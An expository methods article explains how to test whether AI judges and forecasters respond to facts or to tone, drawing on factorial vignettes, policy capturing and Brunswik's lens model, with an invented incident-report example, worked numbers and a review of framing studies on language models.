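# Testing whether AI judges respond to facts or to tone: factorial vignettes, policy capturing and the lens model

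## What the method measures and where it comes from

An AI judge is a language model that rates, ranks, decides or forecasts from written material. Such models now grade other models' work, screen cases and reports, and estimate the probability of future events. People usually check them by counting how often they are right. But written material has a tone as well as facts, and a judge can reach the right verdict from either. Reports of grave incidents tend to sound grave, so a model that responds only to tone will be right about many of them. It will be wrong when a report describes a disaster calmly or a trivial event frantically.

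Before language models existed, psychologists and sociologists spent decades studying what clinicians, managers and survey respondents react to when they judge a case. Their procedure can also test whether AI judges respond to facts or to tone. Researchers write short cases in which facts and tone vary independently, estimate how much each feature changes the judgment, and compare those effects with how well each feature predicts the real outcome.

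### Two forecasters with the same score

In an invented example, a company uses an AI forecaster, an AI judge that gives probabilities of events, to read incident reports and estimate the chance that an investigation will later confirm harm. The reports differ in three facts: whether the incident exposed sensitive data, whether the access was unauthorised, and whether staff failed to contain the problem within an hour. They also differ in tone, which is either calm or alarmed. For example, "Staff closed the account after three hours" can become "It took staff three agonising hours to close the account", which adds no facts for an investigator to look into.

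A cue is any feature of the material that a judge could use. The three facts are substance cues: they ought to affect the judgment under a standard that the researcher states in advance. The alarmed wording is a tone cue, emotional or stylistic wording that adds no relevant fact under that standard. The criterion is the true state or later outcome that the judgment is meant to match, here the investigation's finding. (Strictly that is the finding and not the harm itself, since investigators can miss things.)

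Now suppose the company has an archive of 100 closed cases, and look at only one of the facts, exposure.

| Reports in the invented archive | Number | Harm confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Data exposed, alarmed wording | 40 | 32 |
| Data exposed, calm wording | 10 | 8 |
| No data exposed, alarmed wording | 10 | 2 |
| No data exposed, calm wording | 40 | 8 |

Investigators confirmed harm in 80% of the cases with exposed data and 20% of the rest, regardless of how the report was worded. But the report writers mostly used an alarmed tone when data had been exposed.

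A forecaster that ignores every fact and predicts harm whenever the wording is alarmed gets 68 of these 100 cases right. A forecaster that goes by exposure alone, but misreads it at random in one report out of five, would also get 68 right on average. Anyone who chooses a report's wording can control the first forecaster's prediction without changing the facts. If the company tells its staff to write calmly from now on, the first forecaster will predict no harm every time and drop to 50 right, which is chance level, while the second will still get about 68.

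### The lens model

The lens model represents this situation as a diagram, with the criterion on the left, the judgment on the right, and the cues in a column between them. Lines connect the cues to both ends. The cues are like a lens through which the judge sees an object that is out of direct view. In *Brunswik's Lens Model*, Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster, who cannot observe tomorrow's weather and has to infer it from imperfect signs such as today's temperature and other readings.

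The lines on the left stand for ecological validity, or how strongly a cue is related to the criterion in the world. Those on the right stand for cue utilization, or how strongly a cue is related to the judgment. An arc joining the two ends stands for achievement, the correlation between judgments and the criterion. *The Reality of "Real-Life" Neuroscience* illustrates the terms with someone judging another person's age, where a feature of appearance may be related to age but not affect the guess, or the reverse. In the invented archive, exposure has an ecological validity of 0.60 and alarmed wording one of 0.36. Both of the forecasters above have an achievement of 0.36, so one needs the lines to tell them apart.

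Egon Brunswik, a psychologist who worked in Vienna and later at Berkeley, developed the lens model to study how people judge an object's size or distance using only fallible sensory cues. The lens idea came from his colleague Fritz Heider, whose private notebooks contain a hand-drawn early version. Kaufmann and colleagues think it somewhat misleading to credit Brunswik alone, though they add that experiment and quantification, central to Brunswik's work, did not concern Heider. Brunswik's contemporaries objected to the claim that cues are only ever probable signs. Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, recalls that Clark Hull, a major learning theorist of the day, denied in 1941 that "probability laws" had any place in psychology.

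In 1955 Kenneth Hammond, a former student of Brunswik's, extended the model from perception to clinical judgment. Ten clinical psychologists judged the intelligence of 78 patients from four factors of the Rorschach test, in which patients describe what they see in inkblots. The patients had also taken a standard IQ test, and its scores served as the criterion. Hammond computed the correlation between each clinician's judgments and the IQ scores, and the median was 0.47.

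Most of the shortfall in the clinicians' achievement lay in the cues. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, report that Hammond combined the same four Rorschach factors into the weighted sum that best fitted the patients' IQ scores, and that the result correlated with the scores at 0.479. The typical clinician therefore did about as well as the best simple combination of those cues could have done. When the clinicians had transcripts of what patients had said during the test, their median rose to 0.64. A later review of 249 studies found an average achievement of 0.56.

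The median also hid differences between clinicians. Some relied on cues that had no validity, and others overlooked valid ones. An achievement score would not have shown this, and a clinician who relies on a worthless cue needs different advice from one who has too little information.

The same goes for language models. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) applied the lens model to language models judging whether a human or an AI had written German texts. In a pilot with chat messages, none of four commercial models identified more than 16% of the AI-written messages as AI, although two of the four had written them. Simple classifiers working from short sequences of words separated human from AI texts well, so the texts contained valid cues that the models did not use in their answers.

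### Policy capturing

The lines on the right-hand side of the lens model represent how much each cue affects the judgment. Policy capturing estimates these effects by regression. The researcher collects many judgments of cases with known cues and finds the weighted sum of the cues that comes closest to the judgments. "Policy" here means only the judge's habitual way of weighting the cues.

The name "policy capturing" comes from the United States Air Force. Joe Ward, who worked on the idea at the personnel laboratory at Lackland Air Force Base, tells the story in the Brunswik Society's *Comments on the distinction between "policy capturing" and "judgment analysis"* (2022). In the 1950s the laboratory's researchers saw that assigning recruits to jobs was a known mathematical problem, which they could solve if they knew the payoff from each person in each job. Everyone told them that nobody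 knew those payoffs. The researchers answered that, if so, the Air Force could dismiss its many job counsellors and assign people at random. Since the counsellors were presumably doing something useful, the researchers decided to fit regressions to their decisions and use the predictions as the missing payoffs.

For the invented forecaster, a captured policy might look like this, in percentage points:

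probability of confirmed harm = 10 + 30 × exposed + 20 × unauthorised + 15 × uncontained + 10 × alarmed

Each term on the right is 1 if the report has the feature and 0 if it does not. The numbers 30, 20, 15 and 10 are cue weights, meaning how much each cue moves the judgment with the other cues held fixed. A calm report of exposed data, with authorised access and quick containment, gets 40%. The same report in alarmed wording gets 50%. Alarmed wording therefore raises this forecaster's estimate two-thirds as much as a failure to contain the problem within the hour, which is a problem for the company if alarm predicts nothing.

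Sherer, Schwab and Heneman (1987), in *Managerial salary-raise decisions*, applied the method to human judges in a typical way. They showed supervisors at a private hospital descriptions of employees and asked what raise each employee should get. The descriptions varied in several ways, including whether performance was average or superior, whether it was consistent, whether current salary was low, medium or high, and whether the employee had an offer from another organisation. The supervisors differed appreciably in which of these factors shaped their decisions. Because an average across judges might not describe any one of them, researchers usually fit a policy to each judge separately. With AI, the natural equivalent of a single judge is one model under one set of instructions.

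Such an equation can predict a judge's behaviour very well, but it is a much weaker account of what goes on inside the judge. Hammond fitted a weighted sum to each clinician's judgments of 39 patients and used it to predict the same clinician's judgments of the other 39, and the median correlation was 0.85. Dhami and Mumpower record that Hammond first called clinicians' inferences nearly identical with multiple regression and decades later admitted that he had overemphasised regression. Other researchers have since reproduced human judgments with quite different rules, including some that use a single cue. A test of tone only needs to measure how the output changes when the input changes, and a cue weight describes that.

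A harder problem is that regression can only separate the effects of cues that vary at least partly independently in the material. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used ideas from policy capturing to study 1,396 people who had rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models. The participants had said beforehand how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and helpfulness. Among answers to the same prompt, length, formatting and refusal language, which participants had not been asked about, were at least as strongly associated with their ratings as text measures meant to stand in for those qualities. But longer answers often contain more, and the study did not vary length while holding content constant, so some of the apparent weight on length may belong to content that the text measures missed.

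### Factorial vignettes

Survey researchers avoid this problem by writing the cases themselves. A vignette is a short written case whose features the researcher sets. Each feature that varies is a factor, and each value it takes is a level. A factorial design combines the levels of several factors so that researchers can separate their effects. Peter Rossi developed the approach in his 1951 dissertation, following a suggestion from the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, who had been a fellow student of Brunswik's in Vienna.

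Steiner, Atzmüller and Su (2016), in *Designing Valid and Reliable Vignette Experiments for Survey Research*, describe a full example, a study of whether Austrians think it fair for women and men to earn different amounts in the same job. People asked this directly would probably give the socially acceptable answer, so the researchers instead asked respondents to set a fair income for fictitious employees. The employees varied in gender (two levels) and in education, experience, industry and parental leave (three levels each), which gives 162 possible vignettes. Each respondent saw only a small set, showing either all men or all women, which made the purpose of the study hard to guess. Across all the vignettes, every combination of education, experience, industry and leave appears once with a man and once with a woman, so differences in those factors cannot explain why the women's fair incomes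 are lower, if they are.

The test of the incident forecaster uses four factors with two levels each, which gives 16 vignettes. Eight are alarmed and eight are calm, and data exposure occurs in four of each. Alarm and exposure are therefore unrelated in the vignettes, although they occurred together in 40 of the archive's 50 exposure cases. Any systematic difference between the forecaster's answers to the alarmed and the calm vignettes is due to the wording. The exposure factor serves as a positive control, a change of fact that should change the judgment. Without a positive control, a model that answered 50% to every vignette would pass as immune to tone, even though it also ignored the facts.

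The guarantee covers only what the designers deliberately varied. Steiner and colleagues gave their fictitious employees nine surnames, each tied to one occupation, and noticed only after the fieldwork that a name such as Weber (weaver) could bring associations of its own. They judged the effect negligible, probably rightly. But an AI judge that reads closely into every word could respond to unintended associations like these, and alarmed wording can easily introduce them.

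Researchers already run simpler versions of the design on AI judges. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), a model compares two responses, each followed by a line of text describing its supposed author or source. The model then sees the same two responses with the descriptions swapped. Punctuation, capitals and phrasing stay the same, so a changed verdict must come from either the swap or random variation in the model's output. The flip rate is the share of matched pairs, differing in only one feature, in which the verdict changes.

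### A standard to compare the weights with

Invented vignettes yield weights for the judge but no outcomes to compare them with, because nobody can investigate an incident that never happened. Many studies of people have the same limitation. Dhami and Mumpower describe one in which 81 British judges made bail decisions on 41 hypothetical cases with nine varying cues. The researchers could model each judge's policy and check whether a judge decided duplicate cases alike. They could not examine whether the decisions were good, because there was no record of hypothetical defendants absconding or appearing for trial. Thomas Stewart, a researcher in Hammond's tradition, distinguishes two approaches in the Brunswik Society comments. He says policy capturing generally leaves out the environment side of the lens, while what he prefers to call judgment analysis studies both sides.

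For the forecaster the left-hand side has to come from the archive of closed cases. This is how the three tools divide the labour. Vignettes separate the cues, policy capturing estimates the weight the judge gives each of them, and the lens model adds a standard to compare those weights with. The forecaster adds 10 points for alarm. In the archive, once exposure is held fixed, alarm adds nothing to the rate of confirmed harm, so the 10 points are unearned. (A formula known as the lens model equation carries the comparison further and splits achievement into its sources.)

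Alarmed wording is correlated with harm, but not once exposure is held fixed. Investigators confirmed harm in 68% of the alarmed cases and 32% of the calm ones, which gives the correlation of 0.36. Among cases with exposed data, however, the rate is 80% in either tone, and among the others it is 20% in either tone, so the regression weight of alarm is zero when exposure is in the equation. The raw correlation measures how well someone could predict harm knowing only the tone, while the regression weight measures what tone adds for someone who already knows whether data was exposed.

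The same problem arises on the judge's side. Across the archive, the predictions of the forecaster that follows only wording correlate at 0.60 with data exposure, a fact it never uses. A researcher who looked only at that correlation would wrongly conclude that the forecaster was sensitive to exposure. This happens often in real cases, but it cannot happen in a balanced set of vignettes, where the cues are uncorrelated and a cue the judge ignores has no systematic relation to its answers. Researchers should therefore compare weights with weights and report which cues were in the equation, because leaving exposure out of the archive regression raises the weight of alarm from zero to 36 percentage points.

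Brunswik used "ecological validity" to mean the correlation between a cue and the thing it indicates. Some later writers use the term for a regression weight, and far more use it for the realism of an experiment. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, found that psychologists apply it to tasks, settings, theories and even data, seldom with a definition. In Brunswik's sense, the term applies to cues and not to experiments. For example, alarmed wording has an ecological validity of 0.36 in one company's archive.

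When people ask for realism, they mostly mean something closer to another of Brunswik's ideas, representative design. As Hammond puts it, researchers may generalise only to the circumstances they have sampled. Psychologists applied this rule to the people in their experiments but not to the situations. A study might have hundreds of participants judge the personality of a single stranger, then report a finding about how people judge others.

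*Keep it real* describes Brunswik's objection that designs built from a few hand-picked variables often fail to isolate what they claim to isolate, and impose relations among the variables that do not occur naturally. The second part clearly applies to the 16 incident vignettes. Alarm and exposure point in opposite directions in half of them, but in only 20 of the 100 reports in the archive. This unnatural arrangement also makes the weight of tone easy to estimate, because if alarm always accompanied exposure, we could not tell which of them the forecaster was following. Brunswik's objection does matter when someone expects the error rate from the vignettes to hold for the company's inbox. A forecaster that erred whenever tone and fact disagreed would be wrong in half the vignettes, but might still seem fairly accurate in daily use, as long as people kept writing as they did when the archive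 was filled.

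## Deciding which features count as substance and which as tone

The vignettes for the incident forecaster were based on the assumption that exposed data should raise the estimate and alarmed wording should not. That looks fair given the company's archive, but the same assumption could be dangerous on a hospital ward. Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015) note in *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* that nurses often recognise a deteriorating patient through intuition rather than routine measurement, and that adding "worry or concern" to the signs that trigger a rapid response lets them act on that intuition. An AI judge that sorted ward notes and ignored every expression of worry would miss a cue that the staff want it to use.

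Whether an AI judge should ignore tone depends on the particular decision, and anyone who says that it should must justify this with a standard of relevance. That standard can be explicit rules, later outcomes or expert agreement, and the same sentence can be relevant under one and irrelevant under another.

### Rules, outcomes and experts

Explicit rules are the clearest basis for deciding which features count as substance. If company policy is to escalate every incident that exposes data, then exposure is a substance cue for that decision and the reporter's alarm is not. A rule can also make emotion a substance cue. *Parents’ experiences and perceptions* describes early-warning scores for children in which staff record parent concern along with vital signs. Under such a score, a note about a frightened mother is a substance cue. But nobody has written a rule that settles which of two chatbot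 answers is more helpful, and even a detailed rule covers only the features its drafters thought of.

When the judge is forecasting something, later outcomes are the natural standard. A cue counts as substance if it helps predict the outcome for someone who already has the other facts. This standard is objective, but outcomes arrive late and are noisy. In the invented archive, the estimated extra contribution of alarm is zero. But with only 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about minus 20 to plus 20 percentage points, so the forecaster's 10 points for alarm could still be about right. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way would take about 1,600 closed cases.

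Outcomes can also mislead because the company's investigators read the reports. If alarm makes them more likely to find harm, alarm will look like a valid cue. Hindsight is another problem. According to *Developing a Tool to Support Communication of Parental Concerns*, parents of children who unexpectedly deteriorate often say they had "known" or "felt" that the symptoms were more serious than staff understood. These accounts come only from parents whose children got worse. To learn whether worry predicts deterioration, one would also have to count the worried parents whose children turned out to be fine.

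Expert agreement is usually the easiest standard to get. The company could ask its security staff this week which features should count. But the same staff write the alarmed reports, and if they overrate alarm, they probably share that error. The clinicians in Hammond's study who relied on worthless cues might also have agreed with one another perfectly.

The forecaster's job is to predict the investigation's finding, so there is little choice but to count features as substance when they help predict that finding. Experts can still list the cues to check. For a judge that applies a policy, the policy determines which features count as substance, and outcomes can at most show that the policy is a bad one.

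### When tone carries information

The wording of a report can be evidence about things the writer left out. Someone who watched an intruder copy files, for example, will probably write a more frantic report than someone who found a forgotten login. Similarly, a loan applicant's hardship story may imply that the applicant is less able to repay, but it may also move a lender to help. If an AI judge responded in both ways, the effects could cancel out and the judge would seem unaffected by the story.

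Sher and McKenzie (2006) showed in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* that a speaker's choice between two logically equivalent descriptions can reveal information relevant to the listener's decision. By Bayes' rule, if a speaker is more likely to use description A when some background condition holds, then that condition is more probable after the listener hears A than after the listener hears the alternative, B.

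The same arithmetic applies to tone. Suppose that 30% of incidents involve large losses, and that writers sound alarmed in 60% of those and 20% of the rest. An alarmed report then has a 56% chance of describing a large loss, and a calm one has an 18% chance. A reader who knew nothing else about the incident would have good reason to treat tone as evidence of the size of the loss.

The experiments in Sher and McKenzie's *Framing Effects and Rationality* suggest that speakers do behave this way. Participants rolled a die six times and reported the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. When black came up three times, 83% of those with one black side described the result by the number of black rolls, against 36% of those with five. People tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than expected. In another experiment, participants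 had a full glass and an empty one, and poured water from one to the other. They were more likely to hand over the glass that had started full when asked for "a half-empty cup" than when asked for "a half-full cup". The listeners had picked up the regularity, apparently without noticing what the experiment was about.

Some well-known framing effects look less irrational if a writer's choice of frame carries information. People rate a research team more highly when they read about its success rate than when they read about the equivalent failure rate. In a further experiment, people describing an impressive team were much more likely to give the success rate than people describing a hopeless team with the same record. Readers are therefore right to treat the phrase "success rate" as a mild recommendation.

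It is unclear how far this extends to choices between a sure thing and a gamble. Participants in one preliminary study read the options in full, chose one, and then described both to a committee. Of those who preferred the sure option, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. This is a sizeable difference, so the wording did reveal something about participants' preferences. But most participants described the gamble in mixed terms, unlike the standard problem, and Sher and McKenzie thought there was too little evidence to draw a conclusion.

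Wording can also leak the writer's beliefs rather than facts about the case. "Girls are just as good as boys at math" implies that boys set the standard. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, found that people who were better at spotting such implications were also more likely to go along with them, which supports the idea that framing effects involve inference. But the report their participants read described the two groups as performing equally, so the phrasing revealed, at most, what its author believed. An AI judge that treats an alarmed tone as evidence likewise relies on the writer having been in a position to know the facts.

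### What else the reader infers

A researcher who changes one feature of a vignette wants the rest of the text and the reader's beliefs about the background to stay the same. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, call the condition on beliefs information equivalence. If Z is the version of the text and B is a reader's beliefs about the background that the researcher meant to hold fixed, the condition requires that B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0) for every reader. Randomly assigning the versions does not guarantee this.

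They tested the condition on 3,080 Americans, who read about a country developing nuclear weapons. Half the versions called the country a democracy. As placebo tests, the researchers asked about background features that the label should not have affected, such as the country's region, religion and trade with the United States ten years earlier. With the basic vignette, the two groups' beliefs differed on all ten features. Those who read "democracy" pictured a richer, more Christian country with closer American ties, much as one would expect of a real democracy. Asking readers to think of the situation in the abstract did not help.

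Language models do something similar. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) had GPT-4o-mini play a shopper and varied the price of 40 products. When today's price was higher, the model also gave higher figures for what it had paid last time and for the price of a competing product. Real shoppers bought less as prices rose, but the simulated ones bought more at first and then less, presumably because a higher price changed what the model assumed about the rest of the shop. Although the model was imitating customers rather than judging cases, a judge also has to fill gaps in a vignette.

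The incident vignettes have this kind of gap because they state that data was exposed but not how much. Suppose the researcher asks the forecaster, in separate conversations, how many records were lost. The answers are 2,000 for the calm report and 9,000 for the alarmed one. The researcher then writes versions that give the number, keeping authorised access and quick containment in all of them.

| Records lost, according to the report | Estimate, calm wording | Estimate, alarmed wording |
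|---|---|---|
| Number not given | 40% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 40% | 44% |
| 9,000 | 46% | 50% |

With the number of records fixed, alarm adds 4 points instead of 10. The other 6 match the difference in the forecast between 2,000 and 9,000 records, so they seem to come from data that the forecaster assumed was lost. Those 6 points are a mistake under a rule that only stated facts count. Under the outcome standard, they would be sound at a company where alarmed reports come from larger losses and larger losses more often lead to confirmed harm, but the archive shows no sign of that at this company. The remaining 4 points may be a response to tone alone or come from some other assumption, such as that the intruder still has access.

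The example uses two remedies, stating the fact and asking the model what it infers. Stating the fact works best when the report presents it as established rather than as a frightened witness's claim. But this settles only that fact and closely related ones. When Dafoe and colleagues specified the country's alliances and trade, beliefs about those became more similar across versions, while beliefs about region and religion stayed far apart. Extra details can even make the problem worse. Dafoe and colleagues argue that placing the country in the Middle East would strengthen the link readers draw between democracy and religion. A stated fact may also attract more attention than it deserves. When Gui and Toubia supplied a competitor's price in a Coca-Cola example, their simulated shoppers bought if and only if Coca-Cola cost no more than the competitor, a stricter rule than real shoppers would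 follow.

Asking the model has a different weakness. The question may prompt an inference the model would not have made while judging, and an inference it does make may not affect the judgment. The answers of 2,000 and 9,000 therefore show only that a leak is possible, and the rows with stated numbers are needed to measure its size.

A third remedy is to tell the model that the wording carries no information, for instance because an editing program picked the tone of each report at random. A sensible reader should then stop treating alarm as evidence. If alarm still added 10 points, they would not be a reasonable guess about missing facts. Gui and Toubia similarly told models that prices had been drawn at random, and the error in predicted purchases fell by between 1% and more than 60%, depending on the model.

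Telling the judge that a feature was assigned at random can also go wrong. Dafoe and colleagues told employees in an imaginary firm that a lottery decided who got free childcare, but winners and losers still formed different pictures of the firm, possibly because the winners assumed that there were more places to win. An AI judge also does not normally get such a notice from the company. It is worth running both versions, because the one with the notice tests whether the model can set tone aside, and the one without it tests what the model does in ordinary use.

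### Four things called framing

Research on language models uses "framing" for several different manipulations, and only some of them leave the facts alone.

| Manipulation | Example in an incident report | Are the facts the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional wording | "three hours" or "three agonising hours" | Yes, if the added words make no claim that bears on the decision |
| Gain or loss wording | "60 of 100 accounts stayed secure" or "40 of 100 accounts did not stay secure" | Yes, logically |
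| Source label | "filed by the head of security" or "filed by a trainee" | The incident is the same, but the author is a new fact |
| Selection of facts | mentioning or omitting that the files were encrypted | No |

Gain or loss wording is the easiest feature to check, because the two probabilities must add up to 100%. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, compared statements such as an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of not succeeding. Two annotators reviewed all 240 scenarios to make sure neither version added a hint of severity. Across seven models, the recommendation changed in 32.4% of cases, nearly always to or from "uncertain". The two versions were logically equivalent, though a reader could still wonder why someone chose to mention the chance of failure.

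Emotional and evaluative wording is much harder to vary without changing the facts. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to change only the presentation of a case. In one example, they turn "a post with harmful ideology" into either "a post unsafe for people" or "a contested idea raising an open debate". They treat the facts as identical, but a moderator deciding whether to remove the post would surely want to know whether it is harmful or merely contested. A language model checked the rewrites and rated them highly for preserving facts, and human ratings broadly agreed. This check uses expert agreement as its standard, with the risk that the checker and the judge interpret loaded words in the same way.

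In their results, these value-laden rewrites had average flip rates of 36% to 47% in three models, compared with 18% to 22% for plain paraphrases. Vivid wording, which looks closer to pure tone, flipped no more verdicts than paraphrasing did, though more of its flips came with a large shift in the model's probabilities. Some of the larger effect of value-laden rewrites may therefore be a response to changed content.

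Source labels are facts about who is speaking, and whether they count as substance depends on the standard of judgment. A head of security may know more than a trainee, but an author's job title should make no difference to whether a proof is valid. *The Judge Who Never Admits* uses author descriptions, which are source labels rather than emotional wording.

A test meant to vary only wording can also be affected by which facts it includes. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, offered models a safe option and a gamble. With no further information, the models picked the safe option less often when the wording stressed losses than when it stressed gains, by a gap of between 27 and 79 percentage points. When the models could read up to four cards with more detail, the gap shrank in 17 of 18 comparisons but fell within the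 10-point threshold in only two. Most of the cards counted against the gamble, so the gap may have shrunk partly because the new facts pushed the models towards the safe option under either wording. The result is therefore weak evidence that more information corrects framing effects.

### Whether sympathy can be a reason

For some decisions, people disagree about the standard. Legal formalists hold that a judge should apply the rules to the facts and set sympathy aside. Legal realists reply that judges have never worked that way, and that fairness, experience and social context shape decisions whatever reasons judges give in their written opinions.

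*How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, reports on an April 2026 lecture by the law professor Eric Posner. In one experiment by Posner and collaborators, a defendant's sympathetic qualities marginally influenced human judges but did not influence AI models. "The AI was a formalist," Posner said, and suggested that this might be a weakness. He compared the models to law students, who also apply rules rigidly, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He thinks the models behave this way because they learn from published opinions, which give the official account of how judges decide and leave out much of what actually influences them.

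The formalist has a strong case where people need to know in advance how a rule will apply to them. If sympathy counts, two people who did the same thing can get different verdicts because one was more likeable or had a better writer. The realist's best point is that rule-makers can't foresee every case. Sympathy is sometimes the first sign that a rule is about to produce a result they would not have wanted, and a judge who feels none may miss it. Realists also claim that sympathy does influence judges, but showing that it should takes a further argument, and a model that copied human judges' sympathies would also copy their prejudices.

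Much of the disagreement is about facts rather than wording. In an experiment like Posner's, the sympathetic defendant has different attributes from the unsympathetic one. A realist can think a defendant's circumstances should count and still object if describing the same circumstances more movingly leads to a lighter sentence. Researchers should therefore vary whether the hardship happened separately from how emotionally the text describes it, because a model that doesn't respond to the hardship itself may still respond to the emotional language.

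Whether a feature counts as substance also depends on the stage of the decision. Hardship may be irrelevant to whether someone broke a rule but quite relevant to what the penalty should be. Where the governing standard doesn't settle whether a feature is substance or tone, the honest course is to label it contested and interpret its weight both ways.

### A procedure for classifying features

Researchers can settle most of this on paper before they collect any judgments.

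1. Write down the exact decision, the standard of relevance and who chose it. Include whether the judge may draw inferences from what a report leaves unsaid.
2. List every feature that will vary, and put both versions of the text side by side. Ask readers who do not know the purpose of the test what they would believe after one version and not after the other.
3. If a difference amounts to a new fact, make that fact a factor of its own or rewrite the text until the difference disappears.
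4. Label each remaining feature as substance, tone or contested under the chosen standard, with a one-line reason. Treat source labels and selected facts as separate features, even if other studies call them framing.
5. For each tone cue, name the unstated facts it is most likely to suggest. Decide which of them the vignettes will state and which the researcher will ask the model about in separate conversations.
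6. Date the list and keep it unchanged once judgments start to come in. If a label later looks wrong, report the result under the old label as well as the new one.

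## Building the vignettes

After labelling the features, researchers write the facts of each case first and the tone second, because they need a fixed wording of the facts to check whether a rewrite has changed them. Then they combine the features, check the finished texts and freeze them before giving any to the AI judge.

### Choosing levels and writing the facts

A factor's levels determine what its cue weight means. If the containment factor compares 40 minutes with three hours, a weight of 15 points describes only that difference. The same forecaster might add 40 points for an incident that lasted three weeks. The best levels occur in the company's archive and fall clearly on either side of any line in the standard, such as the one-hour limit.

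| Fact | Absent | Present |
|---|---|---|
| Data exposed | The folder held blank invoice forms. | The folder held customers' bank details. |
| Access unauthorised | The contractor had permission to open it. | The contractor had no permission to open it. |
| Uncontained after an hour | It took staff 40 minutes to close the account. | It took staff three hours to close the account. |

The vignettes deliberately use concrete wording. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, reviewed 143 studies of people's judgment policies and noted the advice to present cues in their original units, such as an age in years rather than "young" or "old". However, in 72 of the 98 studies with invented cases, the researchers had interpreted the cues for their participants. Following the advice matters more in a test of tone than in most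 studies, because a phrase like "slow to contain" is already partly a criticism.

These sentences belong to one base incident, the story that holds the facts together. Here, a contractor's account has shared a folder through a public link. Other base incidents might involve a stolen laptop or a misdirected email, each with its own fact sentences. The study needs several base incidents because the forecaster's response to alarm might be specific to contractors and folders. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, gives the similar example of a moral reasoning study that uses only variants of the trolley problem. Lin also warns that models may have been trained on published test items and may respond to them from memory, which is a good reason to write new incidents.

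For human respondents, a common rule of thumb is to vary about seven factors. Edgar Treischl and Tobias Wolbring, who reviewed 441 publications for the journal issue *Vignette Analysis* (ed. Verneuer-Emre, Eifler and Dülmer, 2022), take this rule partly from a textbook by Auspurg and Hinz. People may lose interest in very simple cases and use shortcuts with very complex ones. Boredom is presumably not a problem with a language model, but each extra two-level factor doubles the number of versions, and a short report with nine varying facts no longer reads like one.

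### Writing the tone versions

The two reports below describe the contractor incident with all three facts present.

| Calm | Alarmed |
|---|---|
| I am filing this report on the standard form. At 9.10 on Tuesday a contractor's account shared a folder through a public link. The folder held customers' bank details. The contractor had no permission to open it. It took staff three hours to close the account. | I feel sick even having to write this report! At 9.10 on Tuesday a contractor's account shared a folder through a public link. The folder held customers' bank details. The contractor had no permission to open it. It took staff three agonising hours to close the account. |

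The two reports differ only in the opening sentence and the word "agonising", neither of which adds a fact. Both openings are 45 characters long. Without the calm opening, the alarmed report would be ten words longer, and a forecaster that gave higher probabilities for longer reports would seem to be responding to alarm.

Filler text can itself affect decisions. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents discriminate in decisions such as lending, compares a 101-character instruction to reason step by step with a length-matched control, a 107-character instruction that doesn't ask for reasoning. But the control includes the words "apply the stated criteria uniformly", which might reduce discrimination. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), a benchmark of rule-governed decisions, uses neutral remarks about things like the weather, which would look odd in an incident report. Even "the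 standard form" could suggest that the incident was routine, so it helps to write several fillers.

Matching length is only one of the controls that a tone test needs.

| Control | Example | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text of matched length | A calm opening sentence as long as the alarmed one | Mistaking a response to length for a response to tone |
| Several paraphrases per tone level | Three calm and three alarmed wordings | Mistaking a response to one word, such as "agonising", for a response to alarm |
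| Tone in both directions | A reassuring version as well as an alarmed one | Mistaking a response to any emotional language for a response to alarm |
| More than one intensity | A worried version and a frantic one | Finding no effect because the wording was too weak, or so strong that the writer lost credibility |
| Tone inside and outside the factual record | "Agonising" within a fact sentence, or a separate opening line | Missing an effect that occurs in only one position, or blaming tone for an altered fact |
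| Positive control for every fact | Both levels of exposure, authorisation and containment | Praising a judge for ignoring tone when it has also missed a fact |

Paraphrases matter with language models because small changes in format can greatly change their answers. Lin reports that Oh and Demberg reversed many of a model's apparent moral preferences by relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". In other work that Lin cites, changes such as extra spaces and different punctuation moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. The alarmed report above has an exclamation mark and the calm one does not, so with a single wording of each, the punctuation could account for the whole difference in the judge's responses. Some alarmed paraphrases should therefore have no exclamation marks.

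The reassuring versions are also useful because someone who wants an incident overlooked will write about it soothingly. Even if alarming wording doesn't raise a forecaster's estimate, reassuring wording may lower it. If both raise the estimate, the forecaster is probably responding to emotional or unusual language in general.

Placing the tone outside the record keeps the fact sentences identical across versions. Any effect of tone then can't come from a fact changed by accident, although it can still come from what the model infers about the writer. Placing emotion inside the fact sentences is closer to how upset people write. If alarm changes the model's estimate only when it is inside those sentences, the researcher should first check whether the rewriting altered any facts. If it didn't, the model may be discounting emotion that it can recognise as comment.

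Every fact needs its own positive control because a model's response to one fact is weak evidence that it noticed the others. A model that reacts strongly to bank details may still have missed how long the account stayed open. If that length of time has no effect on the model's forecasts, the researcher can ask the model in a separate conversation how long the account stayed open, to check whether the sentence was clear.

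Crossing all these controls with the facts would take too many texts. Eight combinations of facts, four emotional tones (two directions at two intensities), two positions and three paraphrases make 192 texts for each base incident, not counting the neutral ones. It is more sensible to use calm and alarmed versions of every base incident and add the other controls for only a few.

### Full and fractional factorials

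The 16 versions of a base incident form a full factorial, because they contain every combination of the three facts and tone. Twelve base incidents, with one paraphrase of each version, give 192 vignettes. Varying who filed the report and whether the files were encrypted as well gives six two-level factors, which makes 64 versions per incident and 768 vignettes in total.

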